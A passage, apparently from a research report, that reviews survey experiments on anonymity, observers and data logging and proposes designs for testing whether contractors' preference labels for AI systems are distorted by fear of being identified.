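For a choice between two outputs on which raters split evenly, 0.11 standard deviations would be about 5 percentage points. Nobody has shown that a number on an annotation screen would have an effect of that size. In the Munich study, Bader and colleagues assigned the versions by section of street instead of by household, and the groups differed in age, employment and district, so the estimates rely on statistical adjustment. Respondents probably had more reason to fear embarrassment than punishment.

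The Geneva hospital staff had more to lose, since admitting an error can damage a career. Perneger and colleagues compared the two groups' answers to 105 questions and found statistically significant differences on 12, when chance alone would produce about five. Seven of the 12 were about the strength of people's regret, and the numbered group reported less regret on all seven. That group also reported feeling less responsible for what had happened.

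This looks like staff being careful, but the evidence is weak. Someone with one strong regret will tend to report several signs of it, so the seven results are not independent. After allowing for such overlaps, the researchers found that the total of 12 could have been due to chance (p = 0.078). They also couldn't tell whether people had toned down their answers or those with the strongest regrets had refused to take part.

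Murdoch and colleagues expected disclosure to rise steadily with privacy. It did not. The men who replied reported the following:

| Reported in the survey | Code on questionnaire | Number on envelope | Separate postcard | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sexual abuse | 14.8% | 33.3% | 13.6% | 0.007 |
| Childhood physical abuse | 57.4% | 59.4% | 75.8% | 0.06 |
| Combat in the Gulf War | 90.2% | 72.1% | 74.5% | 0.09 |
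| Symptoms suggesting PTSD | 85.2% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 0.08 |

The reported rate of sexual abuse was highest in the condition with an intermediate level of privacy. These percentages represent only 9, 23 and 9 men, and the researchers compared many outcomes, so one unexpected result could be due to chance. The groups who replied also differed. Only 33% of respondents in the postcard condition had used VA mental health care in the past year, compared with 54% in the confidential condition and 65% in the envelope condition. Some of this gap already existed in the groups as assigned. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that the privacy conditions may have affected who replied more than how honestly they answered.

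The higher rates of combat and PTSD symptoms in the confidential group may have another explanation. These men had applied to the VA for PTSD benefits, and the survey came on VA letterhead. A man who thought the VA could identify him might have felt that denying his symptoms was risky and reporting them was safe. Murdoch and colleagues did not test this, and the differences could be due to chance. Still, the possibility is another reason to record beforehand which answer people would consider safe.

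### Promises of confidentiality

Researchers usually respond to worries about traceability by promising confidentiality. Bader and colleagues cite a 1995 meta-analysis of experiments by Singer, von Thurn and Miller, which found that these promises had a weak but robust positive effect, and only in surveys on sensitive topics.

A longer or more emphatic promise isn't necessarily better. Bader and colleagues also quote a warning from the survey methodologist Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders that too much emphasis on privacy protection can damage trust and increase nonresponse. People who had not thought about leaks may start to wonder why the researchers are so keen to deny them. In Munich, explaining the number did not reduce its effect, and Bader and colleagues advise saying nothing about such numbers if law and ethics permit. That advice might be acceptable for a number that really is harmless, but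 a company that can identify its raters should tell them so.

Van der Haer and Meidert (2014) report in *Undisclosed privacy* that most early studies of privacy assurances, many connected with the US census, found that the assurances made people less willing to take part. Their own experiment gives only limited support to this idea. They invited 2,623 first-year students at the University of Konstanz to a web survey about their studies. Half received an e-mail with a short privacy statement, and half received a detailed one, which admitted that someone could in theory work out a student's identity from a combination of answers. Students who opened the survey saw the detailed statement on the welcome screen, in bold or ordinary type, and some had to tick a box to accept it.

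None of these changes had a significant effect in the main analysis, but the box's apparent effect depended on the length of the e-mail. After the short e-mail, about 14% of students who had to tick the box abandoned the survey, compared with 24% of those who didn't. After the long e-mail, 24% abandoned it with the box and 19% without. Van der Haer and Meidert think a long e-mail and a box together were too much of a burden. That wouldn't explain why the box seemed to reduce abandonment after the short e-mail. The questions were also not very sensitive, so the experiment provides little evidence about suspicion among people who are afraid.

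A comparison of named and anonymous raters should probably use one or two plain sentences in each condition, similar in length and tone, and end with a manipulation check.

### Named and anonymous ratings of managers

The people who sent the Munich questionnaires had no power over the people who answered them. The contractor is more like an employee who has to rate her own manager, since both have to judge someone who can affect their income. Management researchers call employees' ratings of their managers "upward feedback."

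Antonioni's 1994 field experiment, *The Effects of Feedback Accountability on Upward Appraisal Ratings*, is the usual starting point. In it, employees who had to identify themselves rated their managers more favourably than employees who stayed anonymous. Fear of retaliation is a plausible cause, because a manager can see who gave a bad rating when it has a name on it.

People can be lenient without being afraid. In *Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007), business students played the part of a supervisor and rated a fictitious subordinate on a clerical task. When the subordinate had done moderately badly, students who expected to deliver the feedback themselves gave higher ratings than those who didn't. A subordinate can't easily punish a supervisor, so the students may simply have wanted to avoid an unpleasant conversation. Signed ratings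 of a real manager could be generous for the same reason, so the gap between signed and anonymous ratings probably overstates the effect of fear.

Raters don't have to face a chatbot after criticising its answer, so this awkwardness may be weaker for preference labels, though it could return if they know the people who built the system.

Anonymity can also change how recipients act on feedback. The working paper *The Effect of Anonymity in Upward Performance Evaluations* reports that when employees volunteered negative feedback, managers changed their behaviour less if it was anonymous. Making feedback compulsory reduced this problem. Named and anonymous labels have the same weight in training a reward model unless its developers decide otherwise. But the staff who choose which labels to keep might be more like the managers and treat anonymous criticism as less reliable.

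### Whether anonymous answers are more accurate

Murdoch and colleagues give three possible reasons why people admit to more under anonymity, though survey researchers often assume that the extra admissions are simply true. Anonymity may make the same respondents more honest. It may bring in people with something to hide who would otherwise have stayed away, which makes the sample more representative. Or it may attract too many of these people, which would push the estimate above the true value.

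Carelessness can have the same effect. Suppose 5% of people have done something shameful, and everyone who reads the question answers honestly. If a tenth of respondents instead tick "yes" or "no" at random, the reported rate rises to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%, nearly doubling admissions without anyone becoming more honest.

To find out whether anonymous answers are more accurate, researchers need an independent way to know the truth. Two studies that had one seem to reach opposite conclusions.

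Ong and Weiss (2000), in *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, gave a questionnaire to 155 undergraduates. The researchers had separate information about cheating for 79 of them. Among students who had cheated, 74% admitted it when the questionnaire was anonymous and 25% when it was confidential. Telling students that a behaviour was common or rare had no effect.

Even if every anonymous student had picked "yes" or "no" at random, only about 50% would have admitted to cheating, so carelessness can't explain this result. Students may have feared punishment as well as embarrassment. The less private condition included a promise of confidentiality, but this apparently did not reassure most of the cheaters.

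The study is small, though, and covers only one kind of misconduct among students. Even if all 79 students had cheated and half were in each condition, the 49-point gap would have a margin of error of about 19 points. The gap is far larger than any in the postal experiments, and a repetition might well produce a smaller one. The introduction to *Assessing base rates of sexual behavior using the unmatched count technique* describes a study in which people with HIV reported significantly more substance abuse in anonymous surveys than in confidential ones. The difference is in the same direction as Ong and Weiss's, but a higher reported rate doesn't by itself show that the answers were more accurate.

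Anonymity does not remove all misreporting either. King (2022), in *The Influence of Social Desirability on Sexual Behavior Surveys*, notes that sex researchers have relied on anonymity to get honest answers. But in several studies with anonymous responses, people's need to answer in a culturally approved way still correlated with what they reported about their behaviour.

Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012) present opposing evidence in *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports*. In three studies with college students, complete anonymity sometimes increased reports of undesirable attributes, but it consistently made reports less accurate. Anonymous students were also more likely to satisfice, which means giving answers just good enough to get through the survey. Lelkes and colleagues argue that people take less care over answers they are not accountable for.

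Murdoch and colleagues found a similar hint in their trial. In every condition, fewer men said they received disability benefits than VA records showed. The shortfall was about 15 percentage points in the confidential condition, 12 in the envelope condition and 21 in the postcard condition. The postcard group, which was the most anonymous, was therefore the least accurate on this question, but the researchers didn't test whether the shortfalls differed, and each group had fewer than 70 men.

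This result may not apply to every kind of question. Someone asked how many cups of coffee she drank last month has little reason to lie, but remembering takes effort, so anonymity is more likely to make her answer less careful than more honest. A student can easily remember whether she cheated but may be afraid to admit it, so anonymity is more likely to make her answer more honest. The two results are compatible if anonymity removes both a reason to lie and a reason to answer carefully.

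Preference labels involve both problems. A contractor may be afraid to choose the critical answer, and she also has to read two long answers carefully. Suppose 60% of raters truly prefer the critical answer. In the named group, everyone reads carefully, but a fifth of those who prefer the critical answer choose the polite one out of fear. In the anonymous group, nobody is afraid, but 30% of raters click at random.

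| | Named group | Anonymous group |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that misstate the rater's preference | 12% | 15% |
| Share choosing the critical answer (true share 60%) | 48% | 57% |

The anonymous group produces more wrong labels, but its average is much closer to the truth. Its errors go in both directions and partly cancel out, while the named group's fear-driven errors all favour the polite answer and are large enough to reverse the majority. A researcher checking individual labels would therefore prefer the named group, but the anonymous group gives a better estimate of what raters think overall.

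These figures are invented, and real carelessness may not be so evenly balanced. For instance, raters in a hurry might favour the longer answer. If critical answers tend to be longer, anonymity could push the average too far towards criticism.

Who holds the rater accountable also matters. In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance* (Mero and Motowidlo, 1995), 247 students watched videos of simulated subordinates whose true performance the researchers controlled. Students who had to justify their ratings were more accurate. *Accountability and accuracy in subordinates’ ratings of their supervisors’ performance* (Doyle and Goffin, 2018) compared anonymous ratings of a supervisor with ratings that identified the rater to the supervisor and ratings that the rater had to answer for to an outside consultant. Both kinds of accountability generally produced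 more accurate ratings than anonymity, although some results were not statistically significant.

Experiments of this kind may involve too little danger for being identified to the supervisor to make people less accurate. In *Subordinate Ratings of Supervisor Performance*, Doyle's thesis on the same question, 150 participants rated videos of four trainers, who were strangers and couldn't cut their pay. Raters who were accountable for their accuracy did significantly better than anonymous raters on only one of the four measures, how well the ratings captured overall differences between the trainers.

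Having raters answer to an outside consultant is attractive for feedback on AI systems, because the consultant wants accuracy and has no reason to want praise. But if the consultant sees names, a frightened contractor may worry that they will be passed on. Researchers could instead tell both the named and the anonymous group that an outside team will check the overall quality of the labels, using neutral pairs with a known better answer. This gives raters some reason to take care without identifying anyone, though probably a weaker one than having to justify their own ratings.

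### Evidence on preference labels

There appears to be no published experiment that randomly assigns raters to named and anonymous conditions and compares their preference labels, so the size of any effect is unknown.

A recent preference dataset shows why this would be worth testing and why full anonymity would be hard to offer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers balanced the sample by age, gender and ethnicity. They also collected many conversations from each annotator so that others could study how to adapt a model to individuals. 44% of the annotations include a written explanation of the choice.

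These features make the data more useful, but they also make annotators easier to trace. To study one person's preferences across many conversations, a researcher has to know which labels came from the same person. Even without a name, those labels are linked as they would be by a persistent account or a numeric code. A few demographic facts and several paragraphs in the annotator's own words could make them easier still to identify. Developers who collect data like this can promise to keep names out of it, but they should be wary of calling it anonymous.

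Some of the choices could be sensitive. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One possible reply appeals to the user's faith, and another is secular. Many people would readily state their preference, but someone who has left her religion without telling her family might hesitate, and so might a believer whose colleagues are hostile to religion.

The dataset's design could also be adapted for an experiment. At least ten annotators judged each of more than 2,500 sets of a prompt and its candidate responses. A company collecting similar data could randomly give half of the annotators for each set a form with no persistent identifier, and leave the other half on their usual accounts. Both halves would judge the same responses, so differences in subject matter could not explain a difference in their choices. The company could not use the anonymous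 half's responses to study individual preferences over time, and it would have to do without that half's written explanations, but it would learn whether using accounts changed the labels.

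## Comparing observed with self-administered responses

Removing a contractor's name from a form won't reassure her much if her supervisor is sitting beside her. Survey researchers often face a similar problem when interviewers ask people about drugs, sex and crime in their homes. Their experiments compare what people tell an interviewer with what they write or type alone. Some also examine the effect of bystanders, such as a parent in the room or a classmate at the next desk.

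### What an observer changes

Suppose the supervisor joins the contractor on a video call, reads out two answers about the company's safety record and asks which is better. In the private version, the contractor reads both answers on her screen and clicks on one. The change directly related to fear is that the supervisor no longer learns her choice. But the contractor also doesn't have to speak aloud, can take as long as she likes and has nobody to ask if something is unclear, and any of these differences could change her choice.

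Extra time alone can affect what people report. *Design and Results of the Women's Health Study* (Tourangeau, Jobe and colleagues) cites a 1979 study by Bradburn and colleagues in which longer questions led people to report more sensitive behaviour. Longer questions may give people more time and more cues for searching their memories. People who fill in a form at their own speed might therefore report more without feeling any safer. Self-administered forms can also cause errors, because respondents have to read well enough to follow them without an interviewer's help.

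Responses also depend on who the observer is. In a 1971 survey in Detroit, researchers randomly assigned White respondents to a Black or a White interviewer and asked whether they would mind a relative marrying a Black person. Of those with a Black interviewer, 72% said they wouldn't mind, compared with 26% of those with a White interviewer. Stark, van Maaren and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Social Desirability Pressures on Whites’ Endorsement of Racial Stereotypes*, point out that either group might have been more honest. Some people may have hidden their prejudice from a Black interviewer, while others may have hidden their tolerance from a White one. Similarly, a moderator who obviously dislikes the company could lead a contractor to voice criticism they don't believe.

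*Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) cites an experiment by Lucas and colleagues in which people's responses to a computer depended on whether they believed a human was observing them. Whether anyone actually was observing made no difference. A contractor who suspects a hidden recording may therefore be as careful as one with a supervisor beside her.

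### Answering without an interviewer

Tourangeau and colleagues ran their experiment in Chicago with just over 1,000 women, most of them aged 15 to 35, and 100 men for comparison. The questions covered abortion, sexual behaviour and illegal drugs. The researchers randomly varied five things:

- whether people answered alone or to an interviewer
- whether the questionnaire was on paper or on a computer
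- whether the interview took place at home or elsewhere
- whether a nurse or an ordinary interviewer conducted it
- whether questions about medical procedures or about pregnancies came first

They used every combination of these conditions, so they could estimate the effect of each one separately. Answering alone was the only condition that had a consistent effect.

| What the women reported | To an interviewer | Alone |
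|---|---|---|
| Average number of sexual partners, past year | 1.44 | 1.72 |
| Average number of sexual partners, past five years | 2.82 | 3.87 |
| Average number of sexual partners, lifetime | 5.43 | 6.51 |
| Condom use in the past 30 days | 35% of the time | 47% of the time |
| Any sexually transmitted disease | 17% | 22% |

The difference for sexually transmitted diseases could be chance (p < 0.10), but the others were statistically significant. Answering alone had no effect on reports of lifetime drug use and no significant effect on reports of abortion.

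The result for drugs may be due to the wording of the Chicago questionnaire, which asked only about lifetime use. In two earlier large studies, self-administration increased reports of recent drug use but not of lifetime use. This pattern is consistent with fear of punishment, since an employer is likely to care more about drug use last week than ten years ago. But recent use may also be more embarrassing to admit.

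Most of the questions that privacy did affect carry little risk of punishment. Few people would lose a job over their number of sexual partners, and Tourangeau and colleagues attribute the difference in reported condom use to embarrassment. The experiment is therefore good evidence that interviewers change survey answers, but much weaker evidence that fear causes the change.

Higher numbers aren't always more accurate, either. If a population has no sexual contact with outsiders, its men and women must have the same total number of opposite-sex partners. The men in Chicago reported an average of 24 lifetime partners, and the women reported 6. Chicago isn't a closed population and the sample of men was small, but it's hard to believe both figures were right. Privacy probably moved the women's average closer to the truth, but a higher average from the men would probably have been less accurate.

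Moving the interview out of the home, where relatives might overhear, had no consistent effect. Tourangeau and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about the interviewer than about their families. But this was a weak test of whether bystanders affect answers, because many of the outside interviews took place in neighbourhood restaurants, and some of the women interviewed at home may have had only a baby with them.

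The computer had opposite effects in the two settings. At home, women reported an average of 1.84 partners in the past year on a computer and 1.36 on paper. Outside the home, they reported 1.43 on a computer and 1.68 on paper. The researchers had no compelling explanation for this, though they thought a computer might make people feel conspicuous in public.

Other studies have found effects of a similar size from removing the interviewer. According to Gnambs and Kaspar, the review *Sensitive questions in surveys* found that self-administration increased reports of illegal drug use by a median factor of 1.3 across seven studies.

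### Opinions given aloud and in private

Preference labels are more like opinions than reports of past behaviour, and the evidence on opinions is mixed. ICMA's *Social desirability bias and mode effect* describes a Pew Research Center comparison of telephone and web surveys. Telephone respondents were 18 percentage points more likely to say they were satisfied with their family life, and 14 points more likely to say that gay and lesbian people face a lot of discrimination. These differences are large, but people may just want to sound happy or tolerant when they talk to a stranger.

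Stark and colleagues found smaller differences in a 2008 survey in which 1,009 White Americans rated how hardworking and intelligent different racial groups were. Before that year's presidential election, respondents listened to the questions on headphones and typed their answers privately on the interviewer's laptop. After the election, the same people answered the questions aloud.

In private, 49.3% of respondents rated White people as more hardworking than Black people, compared with 45.0% aloud. The share who rated Black people as more hardworking was also higher in private, at 8.5% compared with 3.2%, so the first difference may not reflect hidden prejudice. On average, respondents rated both groups as less hardworking when they answered privately.

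Everyone answered privately first, and Barack Obama was elected before they answered again, which could also have changed their opinions. Stark and colleagues checked this with a separate online survey in which nearly 13,000 White respondents answered privately both times. The share who rated White people as more hardworking fell by 3.4 points after the election, almost as much as the 4.4-point difference between the two modes. The surveys used different rating scales, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other, but real changes in opinion may explain much of the apparent effect of privacy.

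A company would have the same problem if all its contractors labelled privately one week and under supervision the next. If a news story about the company changed their responses in the second week, the change could look like an effect of supervision. Randomly assigning contractors to private or supervised labelling in the same week avoids this.

### Paper, screens and other people in the room

The type of form can affect what people disclose even when no interviewer asks the questions. In 1998, Turner, Ku and colleagues reported an experiment with 1,690 respondents in a US survey of adolescent males. They randomly assigned respondents to answer on their own, either on a paper questionnaire or on a computer that also read the questions aloud. Estimates of sex between males, injection drug use, and sexual contact with people who inject drugs were at least three times as high on the computer.

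A ratio like this can make a small difference look large when few people report the behaviour. If 1% of respondents admit to something on paper and 3% on a computer, the estimate triples but rises by only 2 percentage points. A feeling of privacy may not be the only reason for the increase, either. Education Week's *Survey Method Unveils More Risky Behavior* (1998), a news report on the experiment, mentions that paper questionnaires can be difficult for young people who don't read well. Some of them may have understood the questions better when they heard them.

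Pooled results suggest a much smaller advantage for computers. Gnambs and Kaspar combined 460 comparisons of paper and computer questionnaires from 48 samples, with 125,672 respondents. They divided the share of people who reported a sensitive behaviour on a computer by the share who reported it on paper. They call this an odds ratio, though that term normally means a different calculation. The average was 1.19, so if 10% of people admitted to something on paper, about 11.9% would admit to it on a computer.

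The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behaviour and 1.17 for substance use. For delinquency and for having been a victim of abuse, the effects were smaller and could have been due to chance. Computers made more difference for highly sensitive behaviours, such as heroin use, than for less sensitive ones, such as smoking.

The presence of other respondents mattered more than most other features of the setting. In the US samples, Gnambs and Kaspar's model predicted a ratio of 1.61 when people answered alone and 1.18 when others were taking the survey nearby. Neither an interviewer's presence in the room nor a recorded voice made a significant difference. These figures come mostly from studies of adolescents and young adults. They describe the advantage of computers over paper, so they don't show how much a bystander would change someone's answers on a computer.

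The ratios can't be applied directly to preference labels. If 90% of raters chose the critical answer on paper, multiplying by 1.19 would give 107%, which is impossible.

Putting a comparison on a screen also doesn't guarantee that raters will be candid. Gnambs and Kaspar excluded surveys that identified respondents, because earlier research had found that computers encouraged openness only when people were anonymous. That research included a 1999 meta-analysis by Richman and colleagues, which mainly covered personality questionnaires and scales that measure the wish to look good. Gnambs and Kaspar report that it found only small and generally insignificant advantages for computers over paper, and that distortion tended to decrease when people were completely alone. Many raters work from a named account, a situation that Gnambs and Kaspar's results don't cover.

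A computer can be less private than paper. In *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting*, a 1996 experiment, 368 adolescents in Minnesota answered questions about drugs, crime, sex and abuse. Those who used paper reported more of most behaviours than those who used computers. Among the computer users, students sitting very close to others reported the least, though these students may have differed in other ways, so distance might not be the only cause. A contractor in an open-plan office may have the same problem, since anyone walking past can see her answers.

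Bystanders affect answers most when they care about the answer and can find it out. Gnambs and Kaspar cite evidence that adolescents report less drinking and marijuana use when their parents are present. In one experiment, this happened with paper questionnaires but not with computers, presumably because the computer felt more private. *The interdependence of determinants for the strength and direction of social desirability* (2007) proposes that a lack of privacy biases answers only when the respondent also wants approval and has a clear idea of which answer will earn it. This could explain why observers have large effects in some experiments and none in others. Blair and colleagues' four conditions for bias imply something similar about fear of a supervisor.

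### When the method changes who answers

Some people will complete a web form but refuse a telephone interview, and others will do the reverse. A difference in results between two methods can therefore have two causes: a selection effect, where different people take part, and a measurement effect, where the same people give different answers.

The easiest way to separate the two is to compare answers with records. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau did this in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* (2008). They randomly assigned recent university graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web survey, and checked their answers against the university's records. Gnambs and Kaspar report that graduates concealed bad grades and low grade averages significantly less on the web than with a telephone interviewer. This is stronger evidence than a higher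 rate of admissions, because the records showed which answers were false.

An invented example shows how the calculation works. Suppose 20% of all the graduates in each group have failed a course, and the records show who they are:

| | Telephone interviewer | Web survey |
|---|---|---|
| Failed a course, among everyone invited | 20% | 20% |
| Failed a course, among those who took part | 17% | 14% |
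| Reported failing a course | 10% | 12% |

Among the people who took part, the reported figure was 7 points too low by telephone and only 2 points too low on the web, so the web survey increased honest reporting by 5 points. The last row shows a difference of only 2 points because the web survey also lost more of the graduates who had failed a course, which lowered its figure by another 3 points. If it had instead attracted more of these graduates than the telephone survey did, the last row would have overstated the improvement.

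It is less clear whether real surveys often involve such a trade-off. *Nonresponse error, measurement error, and mode of data collection*, which uses an alumni survey with the same three methods, calls the earlier evidence for this trade-off relatively sparse.

For preference labels, there is no record of which answer a contractor truly thinks is better. The most practical solution is to keep selection the same for watched and unwatched raters. Researchers can do this by waiting to tell raters whether anyone will watch until they have agreed to take part and finished some practice comparisons. The laptop in the 2008 survey worked a little like this, because the interviewer recruited the respondent before the private questions began. If watched and unwatched raters then leave at different rates, researchers can still calculate a range for the effect.

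They could also ask everyone to judge a few sensitive pairs privately beforehand, to see whether the people who leave differ from those who stay. However, linking the two sets of answers makes anonymity harder to promise.

Without records to check answers against, researchers sometimes judge answers by how well they predict related opinions or behaviour. Stark and colleagues did this with the ratings of racial groups and found that the ratings people gave aloud predicted related attitudes as well as the private ratings, and sometimes better. For example, respondents rated how hardworking White and Black people were, and the difference between the two ratings was more strongly related to their feelings about having a Black president when they had given the ratings aloud. One possible reason is that people took less care in private, as Lelkes and colleagues found with complete anonymity.

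### Observed and private labelling

None of these survey experiments measured preference labels, but companies could adapt them in several ways. They would need to design each version with some care, so that it changes who learns the choice but little else.

Comparing a moderated session with a private one is the closest equivalent to an interview. If one group talks to a moderator while the other works alone, the private group loses help as well as an observer. Moderators should instead explain the task to both groups, then answer questions by text chat. Both groups should read the same outputs on a screen, see each pair for the same minimum time and click on their choice without saying it aloud. The only planned difference is whether the moderator can see the participant's screen.

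The chat could still reveal a contractor's choice if, for instance, she asks whether to ignore rudeness in the critical answer. Moderators can reduce this risk by answering all the questions they can before the comparisons start. The same moderators should also work with both groups, since the Detroit survey shows how much people's answers can depend on who is asking.

A difference between the groups could still come from embarrassment rather than fear. A binding commitment from the company would help to separate the two, as in the earlier four-version design.

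**Labels visible to colleagues compared with private labels.** Raters who can see one another's choices as they work may copy a colleague because they think she is right, which is a change of opinion rather than an effect of fear. To prevent this, nobody in either group should see anyone else's labels until everyone has finished. Raters in the visible group know from the start that their team will see each person's choices afterwards, with names attached. In the private group, the team sees only the totals. Screens should be out of colleagues' sight in both groups so that the private labels stay private.

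It is probably better to assign whole teams, rather than individuals, to the observed or private condition. If one contractor's labels are visible and her neighbour's are private, they may compare instructions and stop believing them. But people in the same team tend to have similar opinions and fears, so 20 teams of ten provide less information than 200 unconnected contractors. Researchers have to allow for this when deciding how many people to recruit.

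**Supervisor review compared with no review.** Removing review would remove both the fear and an incentive to read carefully, so both groups should expect a check on quality. In one group, the supervisor sees every choice. In the other, the supervisor sees only how long each contractor spent and her total score on neutral pairs with a known better answer, and so can't find out which answer about the company she preferred. The second group may still have less incentive to take care on the sensitive pairs, so researchers should also compare the groups' contradiction rates on repeated neutral pairs.

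Screen recording might also slow down a contractor's computer or capture her private messages, and either could annoy her enough to change how she works. Researchers could keep these effects the same in both groups by recording everyone with the same software but permanently masking the choices in one group's recordings. That group could watch a sample clip to see that the mask works. Switching the recorder off just before the questions about the company would be a mistake, because contractors would then know which questions the researchers consider dangerous.

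A recording also differs from a supervisor in the room because it lasts. A contractor may trust her current supervisor and still worry about who will watch the video next year.

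## Comparing logged with unlogged feedback channels

A supervisor may soon forget what a contractor chose, but the company can look up a stored label years later, so logged feedback carries a risk even when nobody is watching at the time. To measure how much that risk changes people's choices, researchers would like to compare a logged channel with one that stores nothing, but the second channel would leave them no answers to analyse.

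Fortunately, the comparison only requires each group's average choices. Researchers can do without names, conversations and, in some designs, individual votes.

### Designs that store less

The company could store each vote without the rater's account or conversation, keeping only the number of the pair of answers, the choice and the version of the instructions the rater read. Everyone has to judge ready-made pairs, because a vote on an answer from the user's own conversation means little without that conversation. The analyst can then estimate how often the raters who read each version chose the polite answer, separately for sensitive and neutral pairs.

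What she can't see is which votes came from the same person, and this makes the results look more certain than they are. Someone who picks the polite answer once will probably do so again, so ten votes from one rater contain less information than ten votes from ten raters. If each rater casts m votes, and the correlation between two votes from the same rater is ρ, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent votes by this factor:

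1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose each group has 200 raters who cast ten votes each, the votes split about evenly, and ρ is 0.2. The factor is then 2.8. Treating all the votes as independent would give a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points for the difference between the groups, but the correct margin is about 5.2. A difference of 4 points would therefore wrongly seem too large to be chance. The analyst can calculate ρ from the logged group, where votes are linked to accounts, but she has to assume that ρ is similar in the unlogged group. Alternatively, each rater could judge only one sensitive pair.

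A company can also keep only group totals. When the contractor votes, the server adds one to a counter and discards the vote. If each rater judges one sensitive and one neutral pair, and can choose either answer or skip, nine counters cover every combination. The analyst can still see, for example, how many people chose the critical answer about the kettle maker but the polite one about the company. Each rater adds one to exactly one counter, so correlated votes are no longer a problem. However, the researchers have to choose their categories in advance and can't check the votes for errors later. They must also hide the counters until plenty of people have voted, because anyone who reads them just before and just after the contractor votes will know what she chose.

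Both designs require raters to trust the company's server. They need less trust if software on their own devices randomly changes some votes before sending them. The company can even store each vote under the rater's name, because nobody can be sure that it is the vote the rater cast. Analysts know how often the software changes votes, so they can still estimate the group's average, although less precisely.

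The simplest design stores everyone's votes in the same database and varies only which truthful notice raters read. One group reads the company's ordinary short notice, and the other reads a full description of what the company stores, for how long and who can see it. The analyst keeps all the usual data, but she measures the effect of describing the logging rather than the effect of the logging itself. Suppose that believing the company can trace their votes makes raters 20 percentage points more likely to choose the polite answer. If 70% of those who read the short notice already believe this, and the full notice raises the figure to 90%, the groups' rates of polite answers will differ by only 4 points.

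| Design | What the company keeps | What the analyst can estimate | What she loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without account or conversation | Pair, choice and condition | Each group's choices on each pair | Links between one rater's votes |
| Group totals | Counters | Each group's choices, in categories set beforehand | Any chance to correct or reanalyse votes |
| Noise on the device | Votes that may be false | Each group's average choices | Precision, and any individual's true vote |
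| Truthful notice only | Everything | The effect of telling people about storage | A truly unlogged group |

A company that wants to know how far fear has already distorted its preference dataset should compare its ordinary channel, with the ordinary notice, against one of the designs that store less. If the logged group got an unusually detailed warning, the experiment would measure how raters behave when they are thinking hard about storage, and they may not have behaved that way when they produced the dataset.

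Both groups should also use the same page and buttons. If the logged group votes in its familiar work software while the unlogged group votes on an outside website, the unlogged group may vote more or less carefully for reasons unrelated to fear.

### Other companies may keep a copy

Even if a company doesn't store votes in its own database, copies can exist elsewhere. Websites often include outside tools for advertising, customer support or measuring traffic, and these tools collect their own data.

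*Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) recorded what 20 popular chatbot websites transmitted when a user typed "pregnancy test near me". Seventeen shared information with at least one outside company. Fifteen sent out the conversation's web address or identifying number. Three of them, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable parts of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, which lets a website's owner replay what visitors saw and did. On Claude and Mistral, a customer-support tool received the user's name and email address as soon as the page loaded, even if the user never opened it.

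Seven of the chatbots also had a private mode. In that mode, the researchers saw no conversation content or user identity going to an outside company. But they tested one short conversation in each mode, and they could not tell from network traffic what the chatbot companies themselves store.

Jazlan and colleagues did not test feedback buttons, but a replay tool on the page where the contractor votes could record her click together with the name in the corner of the screen. The researchers would then have exposed her even though they promised her an unlogged channel in good faith. They should put the form on a page without outside tools, turn off the web server's record of visitors' IP addresses, and check the traffic themselves before recruiting anyone.

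### Why a false promise is a bad shortcut

It would be much easier to tell raters that nobody stores their answers and store them anyway. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) did something close to this in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, an experiment in which 127 people each chatted with one of two chatbots. One introduced itself as a friendly stranger that would not remember what they shared, and the other as a companion that would. The researchers logged every message in both groups.

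Cox and colleagues had approval from an ethics board and disclosed the logging in their paper. They used the logs for debugging and counting words, and did not inspect what people had written. Even so, some participants relied on the promise that their writing would not be saved. One, who had just been discussing loneliness, said they felt all right about being honest because their thoughts "were not collected and saved", when in fact they had been logged.

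Such a lie would be worse for the contractor. She might choose the critical answer only because she believes the promise, and so take a risk she would have refused had she known the truth. The researchers' intention never to look at her name doesn't help much, because a hacker, a court or a new manager might look at it, and she has had no chance to weigh that possibility.

False promises also distort later experiments. In the earlier example, 90% of the named group and 40% of the anonymous group believed that the company could trace their choices, so a 20-point effect of that belief produced a 10-point difference between the groups. Now suppose raters discover that a previous promise was a lie, and 80% of the next anonymous group expects to be traced. The difference shrinks to 2 points. The company might conclude that fear has almost disappeared, when the difference shrank because most raters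 no longer believe its promise of anonymity.

Researchers can often collect the data they need without lying to participants. A participant's browser could count the words in a message and send only the count. In an experiment on chatbot memory, researchers could tell participants that the chatbot will not use the conversation in later chats but that the research team will keep a copy. This would probably reassure people less, but the experiment would still show how much an honest promise reassures them.

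Researchers can withhold a study's purpose without lying about its risks. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, asked ten computer science students to do ordinary tasks with a chatbot, and told them only afterwards that the study was about privacy. Researchers running a fear experiment can likewise describe it as a study of how people judge AI answers, as long as everything they say about storage is true and they disclose any risk that would affect the decision to take part.

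After the experiment, participants should learn its purpose. Normally they can also withdraw their data, but nobody can find and delete a vote that has no link to a person, so the consent form has to explain this before anyone votes. For data that remain linked, *Disclose with Care* provides a useful model. Its participants could edit their interview transcripts, and the researchers asked separately for permission to keep the unedited versions. Nobody refused, though anyone who did would still have received full pay.

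### Telling survey respondents about data sharing

*How Transparency Affects Survey Responses* (Connors, Krupnikov and Ryan, 2019) reports an experiment on whether truthfully telling survey respondents that their data will be shared changes what they report. Researchers in many fields now share their data so that others can check their results, and they may tell respondents so in advance.

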